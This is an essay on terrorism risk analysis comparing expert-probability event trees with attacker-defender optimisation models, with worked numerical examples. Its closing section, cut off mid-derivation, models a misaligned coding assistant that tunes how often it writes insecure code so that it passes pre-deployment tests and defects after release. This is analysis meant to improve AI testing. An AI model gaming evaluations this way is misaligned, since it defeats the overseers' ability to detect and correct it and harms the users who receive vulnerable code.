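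In a 2007 interim report, the committee called the method adequate but incomplete. By the final draft, it had concluded that PRA, as DHS had used it, was "the wrong framework" for risks that depend on intelligent adversaries, and that nobody should base decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected its faults. Five of the reviewers repeated the criticism for a wider audience in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). In the National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, the committee proposed alternatives to a pure event tree, including optimisation models for choosing defences that limit the worst damage an observant attacker could do.

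### The case for experts' probabilities

DHS rejected the claim that its assessment had ignored intelligent adversaries. The intelligence analysts who supplied the probabilities had first discussed terrorists' objectives and decision processes and had taken them into account. They also had incomplete evidence about what terrorists had done. According to DHS, Stephen Pollock, a member of the committee, had argued at a 2007 meeting that an analyst could well combine everything known about an adversary's reasoning into one overall probability.

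DHS's other main argument was that the committee's alternatives assumed terrorists knew too much. A model in which the attacker always picks the most damaging option assumes that he knows which option that is. Biological attacks involve many complicated steps, and even the US government, after a decade of developing computer models, could not always predict the consequences. A realistic model would need data on what DHS called "perceived consequences", the results terrorists expect from each choice, and nobody had such data. DHS thought it easier to judge what terrorists were likely to do from intelligence about their activities than to work out what they believed.

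This second argument is good, because an attacker with mistaken beliefs may overlook the weakest barrier. Modeling an attacker's choices instead of assigning probabilities to their actions also requires expert judgment, since someone still has to say what the attacker wants and believes.

DHS also reported that a second, simpler analysis, which scored the agents on several criteria, had confirmed 75 to 80 percent of the priorities. This does little to answer the committee's objection, because two methods can identify the same threats as the largest today and both be wrong about what terrorists will do after the government strengthens a defence.

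Barry Ezell, Steven Bennett and colleagues extended the defence in 2010, in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. Several of the people involved had taken part in the earlier argument. Bennett had managed the assessment at DHS, and Ezell and a third author, Detlof von Winterfeldt, had surveyed expert opinion for the department's reply. On the other side, Gregory Parnell had chaired the committee and Gerald Brown had been a member.

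Ezell and colleagues measured risk by multiplying the probability of an attack, the probability that it succeeds if it occurs, and its consequences. They called the expected consequences "a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk". As Brown and Cox quote them, they took it for granted that all probabilities are conditional on the analyst's current state of knowledge, and they saw "no fundamental difference in this type of conditioning" between terrorism and natural or engineered systems.

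The argument rests on the familiar view that a probability describes what somebody knows, not a property of the thing itself. A pump either has a cracked bearing or it doesn't, but an engineer who can't see inside can give the crack a probability. Similarly, a terrorist may already have chosen a target, and an analyst who doesn't know which one can give each possible target a probability. Although the terrorist's choice is deliberate and the crack is not, both the engineer and the analyst are uncertain about a fact and have some evidence about it. The analyst's evidence can include the terrorist's aims, skills and knowledge of the defences. A government also has to divide its budget. If it spends everything on protecting ports, it is acting as though attacks on ports were likely or especially harmful, even if nobody writes down a number. Stating a probability at least lets other people examine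 the judgment.

Brown and Cox concede much of this. They say that the logic of assigning a probability to any event "seems impeccable for a single decisionmaker", if one sets aside some problems in the foundations of decision theory.

The difficulty comes when a risk manager uses the probability to choose a defence. An analyst may be justified in saying that, given everything known today, there is a 40 percent chance that terrorists will choose a port. But to value a new fence around the port, the manager needs the probability that they would choose it after the fence goes up, and another probability for every other defence under consideration. Probability theory allows analysts to estimate these, but the 2006 assessment already needed thousands of probabilities for each agent. Even if DHS was right that its analysts had allowed for the intelligence of terrorists, they had done so for only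 one set of defences.

### Making the attacker's decisions into choices

In *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis*, Parnell, Smith and Moxley (2009) built a model along the lines the committee had recommended and demonstrated it on a bioterrorism problem with made-up data. The defender first chooses which protections to buy. The attacker then makes decisions, and the defender responds after the attack. Events that nobody controls occur between these decisions, such as whether the attack works as planned, whether the authorities detect it and how many people it harms. The model keeps probabilities for those events but treats the attacker's and defender's decisions as choices.

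Analysts solve such a tree backwards. In an invented example, a government can buy a stock of medicine against agent X or agent Y. It has a one in two chance of detecting an attack in time to use the medicine. Without medicine, an attack with X kills 10,000 people if the authorities miss it and 6,000 if they detect it, for an average of 8,000. For Y, the figures are 8,000 and 5,000, for an average of 6,500. Each medicine would save a further 4,000 people in a detected attack with its agent, which lowers the average for that agent by 2,000.

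The calculation starts at the end, where the government uses whatever medicine it has. The second step averages over detection and failure to detect, which gives the expected deaths for each agent. In the third step, the attacker chooses the agent with the higher expected deaths. The government anticipates this choice when it compares the results of its possible purchases. An event tree replaces the third step with another average, weighted by experts' estimates of what terrorists will choose. For example, the experts might give X a 30 percent chance and Y a 70 percent chance.

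| Expected deaths | No medicine | Medicine for X | Medicine for Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event tree with the experts' probabilities | 6,950 | 6,350 | 5,550 |
| Attacker chooses the deadlier option | 8,000 | 6,500 | 8,000 |

With the event tree, the medicine for Y saves 1,400 lives and the medicine for X saves 600, so the medicine for Y looks more than twice as good. If the attacker chooses the deadlier option, the medicine for Y saves nobody and the medicine for X saves 1,500. Averaging also gives the lower risk in every column, as it did with the three routes.

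Parnell and colleagues also concluded from their own model that treating the attacker's decisions as random events can change the ranking of the threats and may underestimate the risk. Parnell repeated the point publicly in Newswise's *Risk Analysts Propose New Ways to Assess Terrorist Risk* (2009). Their data were made up, so they showed that such errors are possible but not that the actual 2006 ranking was wrong. If the experts in the example above were right that terrorists prefer Y, perhaps because it is easier to obtain, the event tree would give the better advice. An attacker who cares about ease as well as deaths is still making a choice, but a model that assumes he maximises deaths misrepresents his aim.

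In *A Comparative Analysis of PRA and Intelligent Adversary Methods*, Merrick and Parnell (2011) then applied the rival methods, including event trees, Bayesian networks, decision trees and game theory, to the same illustrative problem, the screening of shipping containers for radiological material. They compared each method's assumptions, the probabilities it requires, the level of risk it estimates and what a risk manager could learn from it.

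They found that estimating the probabilities of an attacker's decisions is complex, particularly when the analyst has to allow for how the attacker adapts to the defender's decisions. Suppose smugglers can use any of three ports or give up, and the government can set screening at each port to low or high. There are eight possible policies. For each one, an expert who gives probabilities directly has to spread 100 percent over four options, which takes three separate numbers. That makes 24 numbers, all of which should be consistent with one another. If raising the screening at one port makes smugglers less likely to use it, the expert has to say where they go instead under each policy.

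A model of the attacker divides the task into smaller questions about how much the smugglers value success, how bad capture would be for them, and how good they believe the screening is at each port. The answers are uncertain, but the analyst can give them once and then calculate the smugglers' response to each policy. Merrick and Parnell concluded that methods of this kind help analysts break down the judgment and see how the attacker adapts and how the risk shifts as a result. Their comparison doesn't show which method best predicts what real smugglers do, since it used illustrative examples with no record of attacks to check against.

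### When the attacker can read the assessment

Brown and Cox replied to Ezell and colleagues with a series of small counterexamples. In the first, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely according to how hard they are to carry out. The attacker sees the ranking and chooses the middle attack, avoiding the top two because the defender may have prepared for them and the bottom two because they may be too unlikely to succeed. The attacks that the experts thought most likely now have a probability of zero. If the experts learn of this and revise the list, the attacker reads the new list and picks the new middle, so any ranking they produce becomes wrong once he reads it.

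In the second example, an attacker with little idea of what will work tries whichever attack the defender ranks highest. This makes any ranking self-fulfilling, because the experts' first choice would prove correct even if they had ordered the five attacks at random. An assessor with a perfect record might therefore understand terrorists very well, or the terrorists might only have been following the assessor's ranking.

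Both examples assume an attacker who can see the assessment or work out what it contains. The 2006 assessment was classified, but secrecy is only a partial remedy, because an attacker can infer part of a secret ranking from where the government places its guards. Brown and Cox mention an attacker who reasons that the defender will give priority to protecting what he values most.

These cases are counterexamples to the claim that conditioning works the same way for terrorists as for machinery, although their decision rules are extreme and a defender who knew either rule could easily fool an attacker who used it consistently. An engineer's estimate that a pump will fail doesn't change the pump, but an adversary who can read an estimate may change what he does. The analyst can't correct for this without knowing how the adversary will use the estimate.

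### When the attacker can do his own research

Brown and Cox's central example does not depend on leaked information. An attacker has the resources for only one of two plans. Both sides know that plan A has a 30 percent chance of success and plan B a 60 percent chance. A successful attack would kill a million people if the target were undefended. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, cutting the deaths if that plan succeeds to 100,000, or lightly against both, cutting the deaths from either to 200,000.

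If the attacker knows only these odds, he picks B. Defending B alone then saves 0.6 × 900,000, or 540,000 expected lives, while splitting the defence saves 0.6 × 800,000, or 480,000. In this case, the conventional advice to protect against the more promising attack is correct.

Now suppose that the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 60 percent chance that he learns it will, and he goes ahead. Otherwise he falls back on A, which still has its 30 percent chance. Defending B alone saves 540,000 lives, exactly as before. Splitting the defence now saves

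0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000

The extra 96,000 come from attacks with plan A, which an analyst would have ignored because A looked like the worse choice. The experts' estimates of 30 and 60 percent were right, but the analyst would have wrongly assumed that the attacker would act on the same information as the defender.

The quality of the research matters too. If the attacker could learn only that B's chances were 80 or 40 percent, and A's 35 or 25 percent, he would choose B whatever he found, so the defender should protect B. Brown and Cox also consider an attacker who can find out for certain whether each plan would work, and who uses A if both would. The table shows the probability of each attack in the three cases and the expected deaths based on their figures, assuming that the two plans succeed or fail independently.

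| What the attacker can learn | Probability of attack A | Probability of attack B | Expected deaths, B defended | Expected deaths, defence split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that changes his choice | 0 | 1 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B will work | 0.40 | 0.60 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan will work | 0.30 | 0.42 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Brown and Cox draw a conclusion from the last case that their numbers don't support. They write that the defender's risk is lowest when the attacker can research both plans, since he will sometimes find that neither works and give up. Research does lower the probability of an attack from 1 to 0.72, but every one of those attacks succeeds. Without research, the attacker always attacks and succeeds 60 percent of the time. With no defence, research therefore raises expected deaths from 600,000 to 720,000. It prevents only attacks that would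 have failed. That would help a defender who suffers heavily from failed attacks, but the example includes no such harm.

The main result holds despite this slip, because it requires only that the attacker can investigate his own options before committing himself. He doesn't need to have seen the assessment, or even to know that one exists. The same is true of Brown and Cox's patient attacker, who waits for better odds.

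### Why a good record can mislead

In Brown and Cox's last example, a defender has records of 2,111 past attacks of two types and can improve the defence against only one. Type A attacks succeeded 46 percent of the time and type B attacks 11 percent, so A looks like the more urgent problem. Even if some attackers switch to B, one might expect them to fail more often.

But the attackers know something that the records leave out. Some of them are well trained and others are not.

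| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Strong attackers | 500 of 1,000 succeeded (50%) | 10 of 11 succeeded (91%) |
| Weak attackers | 5 of 100 succeeded (5%) | 100 of 1,000 succeeded (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 succeeded (46%) | 110 of 1,011 succeeded (11%) |

For both groups, B is the easier attack. A has the higher overall success rate only because strong attackers made most of the attempts at A and weak attackers made most of the attempts at B. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. If the defender spends money to strengthen A and this drives attackers to B, the success rate of each group roughly doubles. If all of them switched and succeeded at the rates in the table, the overall success rate would rise from 29 percent to about 49 percent.

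Here too, the attackers need only respond to the stronger defence at A, and need not have seen any assessment. If everyone carried on as before, strengthening A would prevent some attacks from succeeding and do no harm.

The example doesn't explain why the strong attackers had nearly always chosen A when B is so much easier. Attackers who cared only about success, and who knew these odds, would have switched long ago. Brown and Cox allow for costs, constraints and local opportunities in the attackers' decisions, and something of that kind must have kept the strong attackers at A. Whether a better defence would drive them to B depends on how large those costs are, which the table doesn't show. The 91 percent figure also comes from just 11 attacks. An analyst who recorded each attacker's skill would notice the reversal, but would still need to know why the strong attackers had chosen A before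 predicting what they would do next.

A dispute over real forecasts raised a similar problem. In a letter, Ezell and Andrew Collins defended the record of intelligence analysis and pointed to a crisis-warning project run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, that aimed for 80 percent accuracy. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered with Sean O'Brien's evaluation of the project, which found that a naive model could come close to the target using past values of what it was predicting and a few facts about a country, such as its population and whether it had mountains. A model that used only the past values might score well but would miss the start and end of every conflict. High accuracy when little changes is therefore weak evidence of how well a model will predict what follows a change, such as the one a new defence is meant to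 cause.

### What remained in dispute

By the end, the two sides agreed on more than their language suggested, and nobody claimed that terrorists fail to adapt. DHS accepted that it needed to improve its treatment of intelligent adversaries and had budgeted for work on decision models. The committee had recommended expert judgment as part of the solution. Brown and Cox wrote that the usefulness of PRA depends on how it is done, and they accepted that analysts can model what an attacker may learn.

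Ezell complained that Brown and Cox had offered toy examples, with no proof that their methods would work on a problem of realistic size. Brown and Cox replied that one small counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. That is logically correct, and their examples do disprove the claim that the three-factor formula always ranks defences correctly. But Ezell and colleagues had made the weaker claim that expected consequences are a useful first indicator. Refuting that would require showing that the errors are common or large in practice, and neither side had the data.

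The remaining disagreement was about where the probabilities come from. Ezell thought it obvious that intelligence analysts consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox answered that analysts can't take account of knowledge they don't have, and that the probabilities of an attacker's actions may then be undefined from the defender's point of view. They also concluded from Philip Tetlock's research on political forecasting that expert probabilities for the actions of foreign leaders and combatants tend to be slightly less useful than random guesses.

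The stronger form of their answer goes too far. In their own example, the defender doesn't know what the attacker's research will reveal, but can still calculate that the attacker will choose B with probability 0.6 and A with probability 0.4. Those numbers come from a model of what the attacker wants and what he may discover. If Tetlock's findings apply here, they cast doubt on experts' guesses about an attacker's aims as well as his actions, so basing the probabilities on a model of the attacker doesn't avoid that doubt.

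Others had already sought a position between the two. McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy (2007), in *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection*, kept probabilities of attack but let them shift as security investments changed the adversary's preferences. Rios and Rios Insua derived the probabilities from the defender's uncertainty about the attacker's aims and beliefs. The tension continued well after 2011. *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* (2019) still describes the need to estimate the probabilities of other people's actions as the recurrent problem of decision analysis.

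In Brown and Cox's example, the defender can choose between the two plans without directly guessing the probability of each attack. That probability follows from r, the probability, in the defender's judgment, that the attacker can find out whether B will work, assuming he can otherwise learn nothing useful. From the first two rows of the table of expected deaths, defending B alone leads to 60,000 + 120,000r deaths, and splitting the defence leads to 120,000 + 24,000r. The two are equal when r is 0.625, so the defender should protect only B if r is lower and split the defence if it is higher.

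Ezell and colleagues could accept this as ordinary conditioning on what the analyst knows. Brown and Cox would ask what evidence the defender has for r. If there is none, they recommend the choice with the smallest expected loss in the worst case. Of the two defences in the table, that is splitting. It leads to at most 144,000 expected deaths, while defending B alone can lead to 342,000. But if the attacker turns out to be unable to learn anything useful, splitting leads to 60,000 more expected deaths than defending B alone.

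## How do attacker-defender models set priorities?

Before he joined that dispute, Gerald Brown had developed an alternative with three colleagues at the Naval Postgraduate School. In their attacker-defender models, the attacker picks the most damaging attack within his means, and the defender plans with this in mind. *Defending Critical Infrastructure* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2006) sets out the method and applies it to an oil reserve, a stretch of border and a power grid. The National Academies committee proposed optimisation models of this kind. They require no estimate of how likely each attack is, and they produce a set of protections for a given budget rather than a ranking of individual protections.

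### The order of moves

The defender first chooses which protections to buy. The attacker sees them and chooses what to attack. The defender then uses whatever still works to limit the damage, for example by sending power around a broken line.

In some problems the last move adds little, and the first two are enough. Let w stand for a defence plan that the defender can afford, x for an attack that the attacker can carry out, and L(w, x) for the resulting loss. The defender's problem is then

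min over w of [ max over x of L(w, x) ]

One solves this from the inside out. For each defence, find the attack that does the most damage, then choose the defence for which that damage is smallest. This is a min-max problem. Including the last move adds another layer. If y is a way of running the damaged system and C(y) is its cost, with a penalty for any customers left without service, the problem becomes

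min over w of [ max over x of [ min over y of C(y) ] ]

where the damage limits the choice of y. The innermost step of this min-max-min problem matters because a busy component may be easy to work around, while losing a minor one may leave no alternative.

Neither formula contains the probability that the attacker chooses x. The analyst has to specify which attacks are possible, what resources the attacker has and what he wants. In an oil pipeline example, Brown and colleagues suppose that, according to intelligence reports, terrorists can form at most T squads, so the possible attacks are all combinations of up to T pipeline segments. A defender who is only guessing at T should solve the problem for a range of values. Brown and colleagues also assume that the attacker wants to maximise the same loss that the defender wants to minimise.

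They also assume that the attacker sees the defences and understands the system perfectly. They call these assumptions "strong but prudent", because an attacker who knows less or makes mistakes can't do more damage than the defender has planned for. The National Academies committee made the same point about aims, saying that a defender who has planned for terrorists trying to kill as many people as possible will do better than expected if the terrorists have a different aim.

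### Two sites and one unit of protection

Suppose an attack would cause a loss of 100 at one site and 60 at another. The defender has one unit of protection to divide between them, and giving a site x units reduces its loss by the fraction x. If the first site gets x and the second gets 1 − x, an attack causes a loss of 100(1 − x) at the first site or 60x at the second.

If the attack is random and equally likely to hit either site, the expected loss is

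0.5 × 100(1 − x) + 0.5 × 60x = 50 − 20x

The expected loss is lowest, at 30, when x is 1, so all the protection should go to the first site. But a strategic attacker who sees this allocation will hit the second site and cause a loss of 60.

Against a strategic attacker, the defender has to minimise the larger of the two losses. Raising x lowers the loss at the first site and increases it at the second, so the best x is where the two are equal:

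100(1 − x) = 60x

This gives x = 0.625 and a loss of 37.5 wherever he attacks.

| Share for the first site | Expected loss, random attack | Loss, strategic attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 60 |
| 0.625 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 50 |

Compared with fully protecting the first site, the min-max split raises the defender's expected loss by 7.5 if the attack is random and lowers it by 22.5 if the attacker is strategic. In the mixed case that Shan and Zhuang study, the split is therefore better when the probability that the attacker is strategic exceeds one in four.

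Golany and colleagues found the same contrast between concentrating and spreading protection in a more general model, which also assumes that protection has a linear effect. They found that neither solution matches the common practice of allocating resources proportionally. In the example, dividing the unit in proportion to the possible losses does give the min-max split of 0.625 and 0.375, but only because there are two sites and one unit. If there is also a third site that would lose 20, a proportional division gives it 0.11 of the unit and leaves a loss of 44 at the first site. The min-max solution gives the third site nothing, since an attack there would do less damage than one elsewhere, and keeps the worst loss at 37.5.

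The right priority also depends on the budget. If the defender of the original two sites had only 0.4 of a unit, they should put all of it into the first site, which would reduce the loss there to 60, the same as at the second. They should then split any further protection, with three-eighths going to the first site and five-eighths to the second. Putting all of the further protection into one site would not help, because the attacker would choose the other. A fixed-probability ranking based on equally likely attacks would put the first site at the top whatever the budget.

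The main weakness of min-max models is that they protect only against the attacks on the analyst's list. If an attack on a third site that nobody thought of would cause a loss of 50, the attacker will go there, however carefully the defender has balanced the first two. If the defender had known about that site, the best three-way split would have kept the loss to about 43. A missing branch in an event tree may cause only a small error if the branch is unlikely, but a strategic attacker will use a missing option whenever it is the best one he has.

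Asking people to play the attacker is a partial remedy. Brown and colleagues had teams of military officers gather public information about real systems and look for the most damaging attacks. Some of the attacks they found avoided the components that seemed most important when the teams considered one failure at a time.

### Which power lines to protect

The power grid in Brown and colleagues' paper is a standard test system with 48 junctions and 69 lines. The attacker can destroy four lines, and the defender can make eight invulnerable. With no defence, the worst attack costs $915,023 an hour, mostly from unmet demand. The best defence reduces the cost of the worst attack to $421,028 an hour. It protects only two of the four lines destroyed in the undefended case, even though the defender could protect all four.

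When Brown and colleagues forced the defence to cover all four lines from the original attack and chose the other four optimally, the worst attack cost $538,192 an hour, almost 28 percent more than under the best defence. The best defence leaves two of the original four lines unprotected, but the attacker targets four lines outside the original attack, presumably because the unprotected two are good targets only in combination with the other pair. An engineer who ranked lines by their part in the original attack would have wasted some of the protection.

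The min-max-min problem is hard to solve, so the study could handle only a modest test system. There are about 8.4 billion ways to choose which eight of the 69 lines to defend, and the attacker has hundreds of thousands of possible attacks against each choice. An algorithm can avoid checking them all by starting with any defence, finding the worst attack on it and adding that attack to a list. It then finds the defence that does best against the listed attacks, adds the worst attack on that defence to the list, and repeats. The best defence's loss against the listed attacks can't exceed the true optimum, because the list leaves some attacks out. The loss from the worst attack on any actual defence can't be less than the optimum. When these two losses are equal, the algorithm has found an optimal defence and can stop.

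In *Solving Defender-Attacker-Defender Models for Infrastructure Defense*, Alderson, Brown and colleagues (2011) developed a decomposition method for such problems and a realistic version for transport networks. The main weakness of the three-move version is still the amount of computation it needs. Each step of the search requires solving another optimisation problem, and the whole search has to be repeated if the defender is unsure how many targets the attacker can hit.

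### Why no single list works

The military usually sets priorities by ranking assets and protecting as many as it can afford, starting from the top. Brown and colleagues object that the best two things to protect may not include the best single one. They compare this to placing a town's bomb-disposal trucks. A single truck should go in the most central location, but two trucks may have better average response times from two other locations.

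The damage an attacker can do behaves the same way. Suppose a city's water flows through one group of pipes into a basin, where it all mixes, and then through a second group to the city. The first group has pipes with capacities of 50, 20, 15 and 15, and the second has pipes with capacities of 45, 45 and 10. Each group can carry 100, so the city gets 100. The most damaging single loss is the 50 pipe, which cuts the supply to 50, while losing a 45 pipe cuts it only to 55.

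If two pipes fail, the worst pair is the two 45s, which leaves the city with 10. The worst pair that includes the 50 pipe leaves 30. The 50 pipe therefore belongs at the top of the list for one failure but not for two. The table shows how this affects a defender who can make one pipe invulnerable.

| Pipe protected | Water left after the worst single loss | Water left after the worst pair of losses |
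|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 10 |
| The 50 pipe | 55 | 10 |
| One of the 45 pipes | 50 | 30 |

The defender should protect the 50 pipe against an attacker who can destroy one pipe, and a 45 pipe against an attacker who can destroy two. No ranking of the pipes is correct in both cases. RAW wouldn't show this because it is calculated for the loss of one component at a time, and measuring the flow through each pipe wouldn't help either. The defender has to work out how the whole system performs after each combination of losses. In the textbook chapter *Operational Energy Vulnerability and Resilience*, Eisenberg and Alderson (2024) still describe listing and ranking assets as a common approach to military energy systems, and mark it "not recommended".

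### When to leave a site undefended

In the models so far, the attacker wants to cause exactly the losses the defender fears. Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007), in *Choosing What to Protect*, consider a defender who doesn't know how much the attacker values each site. An earlier report on the same model, also titled *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005), gives the example of terrorists who prefer a famous landmark to a target whose loss would do more harm.

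Suppose an attack on site i succeeds with probability pᵢ, which depends on how well the defender protects the site. A successful attack is worth aᵢ to the attacker and causes the defender a loss of dᵢ. The attacker sees the protections and attacks the site with the largest aᵢpᵢ. The defender knows only a probability distribution for the attacker's values, so with two sites, the probability of an attack on site 1 is the probability that a₁p₁ exceeds a₂p₂. That probability changes whenever the defender changes either site's protection.

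Bier and colleagues found that the best plan sometimes leaves a site with no protection. This is most likely when the budget is tight and the sites differ greatly in value. Bier thought both conditions held in the United States, and questioned a rule that guaranteed each state 0.75 percent of federal terrorism preparedness grants regardless of its risk.

A large number of similar sites can have the same effect. If the defender can't tell which of N sites the attacker prefers, each has a 1/N chance of attack. As N grows, the expected benefit of protecting any one site shrinks while the cost stays roughly the same, and eventually it isn't worth protecting any of them.

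Bier and colleagues also found that a site can be too secure. For instance, suppose a successful attack costs the defender 30 at site 1 and 100 at site 2. Attacks on site 2 succeed half the time, and the defender can't improve on this. Suppose also that, given what the defender knows about the attacker, the chance of an attack on each site is proportional to its chance of success. If attacks on site 1 succeed one time in ten, the attacker goes there with probability 1/6, and the expected loss is

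1/6 × 0.1 × 30 + 5/6 × 0.5 × 100 = 42.2

If the defender lets the success probability at site 1 rise to 0.5, attacks on the two sites become equally likely and the expected loss falls to 32.5, because site 1 draws some attacks away from the site that matters more. Removing all protection from site 1, so that attacks there always succeed, would raise the expected loss to 36.7.

As in the three-route example, extra protection can do harm when the attacker's aims differ from the defender's. Bier warns that overspending on minor sites can waste money and also push attacks towards more important sites. When each site has its own owner, the owners tend to spend too much in total, because some of their spending only pushes the attacker towards their neighbours.

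Bier also considers deterrence. If an attacker loses K by attacking, through resources spent or retaliation, he attacks only when the largest aᵢpᵢ exceeds K. Raising K from a low level makes protection more valuable, because protection can then prevent some attacks altogether. Once K is high, attacks are already unlikely, so protection is less valuable. A defender with very many sites may do better to raise K than to strengthen the sites one by one.

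### Whether to hide the defences

Bier found that a defender does better by making the defences public, while Brown and colleagues concluded that secrecy can be valuable. They differ partly because Bier's model lets the defender vary protection continuously. In the first two-site example, a visible split of 0.625 and 0.375 limits the loss to 37.5, and hiding the split would gain nothing against an attacker who reasons well.

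But suppose the protection is a single guard, who can be at only one site at a time. If the attacker can see the guard, the defender's best option is to post him at the first site and lose 60 at the second. If the guard's position is secret and he spends a randomly chosen 62.5 percent of days at the first site and the rest at the second, an attacker who knows only this percentage can expect to do 37.5 in damage at either site.

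Brown and colleagues found a much larger effect on the border near Yuma, Arizona. An infiltrator chooses among routes made up of many stretches of road or footpath, and has some probability of getting through each stretch unnoticed. If detections are independent, his probability of getting through a whole route is the product of the probabilities for its stretches. He takes the route with the highest product. With the existing security, he has a 4 percent chance of being caught. Adding a checkpoint, an observation post, two road patrols, sensors and a helicopter, all visible, raises this to 7 percent, and adding a second checkpoint raises it to 11 percent.

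Hiding one sensor field and two roadblocks on his usual route raises it to 60 percent. Brown and colleagues doubt the absolute figures but find the comparison plausible. They also expect infiltrators to catch on eventually, so the benefit of surprise wouldn't last.

### Estimating what the attacker wants

A defender who doesn't want to assume the worst can use adversarial risk analysis to estimate the attacker's aims. Rios and Rios Insua illustrate this with the choice of whether to put undercover marshals on flights, a decision terrorists can't observe. They consider two kinds of terrorist, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. For each kind, they give distributions for how much the terrorist values a successful hijacking, how likely he thinks it is to succeed with and without marshals, and how likely he thinks marshals are to be on board.

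A computer then draws a set of values from these distributions 10,000 times and works out whether a terrorist with those values would attempt a hijacking. The first kind attempts it in 84 percent of the draws and the second in 39 percent, so the overall probability of an attempt is

0.8 × 0.84 + 0.2 × 0.39 = 0.75

The defender can use this number like any other probability. On the defender's scale, which counts both cost and security, using marshals scores 74.0 and not using them scores 45.9. If the other figures stay the same, using marshals remains the better choice as long as the probability of an attempt is above about 0.31, so the estimate could be badly wrong without changing the decision.

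If the attacker can see the defence, the analyst has to rerun the simulation for each possible defence. Some analysts take a shortcut by making the probability of each attack proportional to how attractive it looks to the attacker. *Critical Asset and Portfolio Risk Analysis for Homeland Security* (McGill, 2008) includes a model of this kind, called proportional attractiveness, to allow for attackers who shift towards attractive targets. Rios and Rios Insua argue against a similar proposal, on the grounds that an attacker who maximises his expected gain would always take the best option.

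The main weakness of adversarial risk analysis is that the defender may not know the attacker's aims. In the first two-site example, suppose there is a probability s that the attacker cares only about the second site, perhaps for its symbolic value, and will attack it however well the defender protects it. Otherwise he seeks the greatest damage. The min-max split is still best if s is below 0.625, but above that the defender should move all the protection to the second site. If s is 0.7, moving it lowers the expected loss from 37.5 to 30. But if the defender has misjudged the attacker, the unprotected first site could suffer a loss of 100.

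The attacker's beliefs are no easier to estimate. His actions may depend on what he expects the defender to do, which depends on what he thinks the defender expects of him, and so on. Rios and Rios Insua follow this chain until they run out of information. They then assume a distribution that favours no particular answer and test whether a different assumption would change the decision.

### Using a range of probabilities

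Robust optimisation needs less detail about the attacker. The defender chooses a set of possible probabilities, works out each plan's highest expected loss within that set, and picks the plan with the lowest such loss. The same method works for other unknowns, and *Robust Strategy against Unknown Risk-averse Attackers in Security Games*, by Qian, Haskell and Tambe, applies it to attackers whose degree of risk aversion is unknown.

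In the first two-site example, let π be the probability of an attack on the first site. The expected loss is

π × 100(1 − x) + (1 − π) × 60x

If π is 0.375, a unit of protection is equally useful at either site, because 0.375 × 100 equals 0.625 × 60. If the defender is sure that π is between 0.4 and 0.6, protection is always worth more at the first site, so all of it should go there, which keeps the expected loss to at most 36. If the range is 0.3 to 0.6, the min-max split is best, with an expected loss of 37.5. The same split is best for the full range from 0 to 1, so here robust optimisation gives the min-max answer even when the defender is only moderately uncertain.

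But the range has to include the attacker's response to each defence, as well as the uncertainty about what he is doing now. Suppose the defender estimates a range of 0.4 to 0.6 from past attacks and puts all the protection at the first site. A strategic attacker will switch to the second site, so π falls to 0 and the loss is 60 instead of the defender's expected maximum of 36.

A wide enough range avoids this mistake but can make the defender too cautious, which is the main weakness of robust optimisation. The National Academies committee considered such caution good management, but Bier points out that nobody would advise the United States to spend its whole security budget on defence against smallpox, however terrible an attack might be. Terrorists may not have the virus, or may fear that it would spread to their own communities. A defender can rule out some of the worst possibilities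 for reasons like these, but justifying a narrower range requires evidence about how the attacker responds to defences.

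## Can testing supply the probabilities for a strategic AI system?

Developers can run an AI system thousands of times before it has any real power and count how often it misbehaves, which no port authority can do with a terrorist. Engineers estimate a pump's failure probability in much the same way, by dividing the number of failures by the number of starts. If this worked for AI misbehaviour, analysts could take the probabilities of basic events from test records and rely less on experts' guesses.

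The method suits a pump because a pump behaves on the test stand much as it does in the plant. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that the rate of harmful outputs in a test depends on how the testers try to provoke harm, which outputs they count as harmful and how they sample the cases, as well as on the AI model. With a strategic system, the rate may also depend on what the system stands to gain or lose from the result.

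### A coding assistant with a clean record

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) uses a small model to show what difference this makes. A company has built a coding assistant and worries that it may deliberately write code with security holes. On each task the assistant either complies, by writing secure code, or defects, by writing vulnerable code. The company runs 1,000 tests and deploys the assistant only if no test reveals a defection. People would then use it 10,000 times. Before testing, the company thinks the assistant is equally likely to be aligned, in which case it always complies, or misaligned, in which case it would prefer to defect after deployment.

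The simplest way to interpret a clean record is to treat the misaligned system like a pump. Suppose it defects at random on 1 percent of tasks. Its chance of getting through all the tests is

0.99^1000 = 0.000043

An aligned system passes every time, so a clean record lowers the odds of misalignment from even to about 1 to 23,000. A misaligned system that passed would defect about 100 times in use. At those odds, the expected number of defections after a clean record is about 0.004.

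### When the system sets its own rate

Now suppose that the misaligned system chooses its defection rate, p, to best serve its aims. It knows the company's rule, but it can't tell a test from a real task and doesn't remember earlier tasks, so p has to be the same throughout. This version comes from a game that *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) analyses in more detail. Developers can keep an AI system from remembering earlier tasks by starting every run from the same saved state, though it would be strange to assume such forgetting in a human suspect.

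Let each defection in use be worth 1 to the system and each act of compliance in use be worth u. If the company doesn't deploy it, the system gets 0. Its expected payoff is

10,000 × (1 − p)^1000 × [p + (1 − p)u]

where (1 − p)^1000 is the chance of passing the tests. Take the case in which u is 0, so that the system gains nothing by complying. It then has to maximise (1 − p)^1000 × p. A higher p means more defections in use but a lower chance of getting there. At the best p, the gain and the loss from a small change are equal:

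(1 − p)^1000 = 1000 × p × (1 − p)^999

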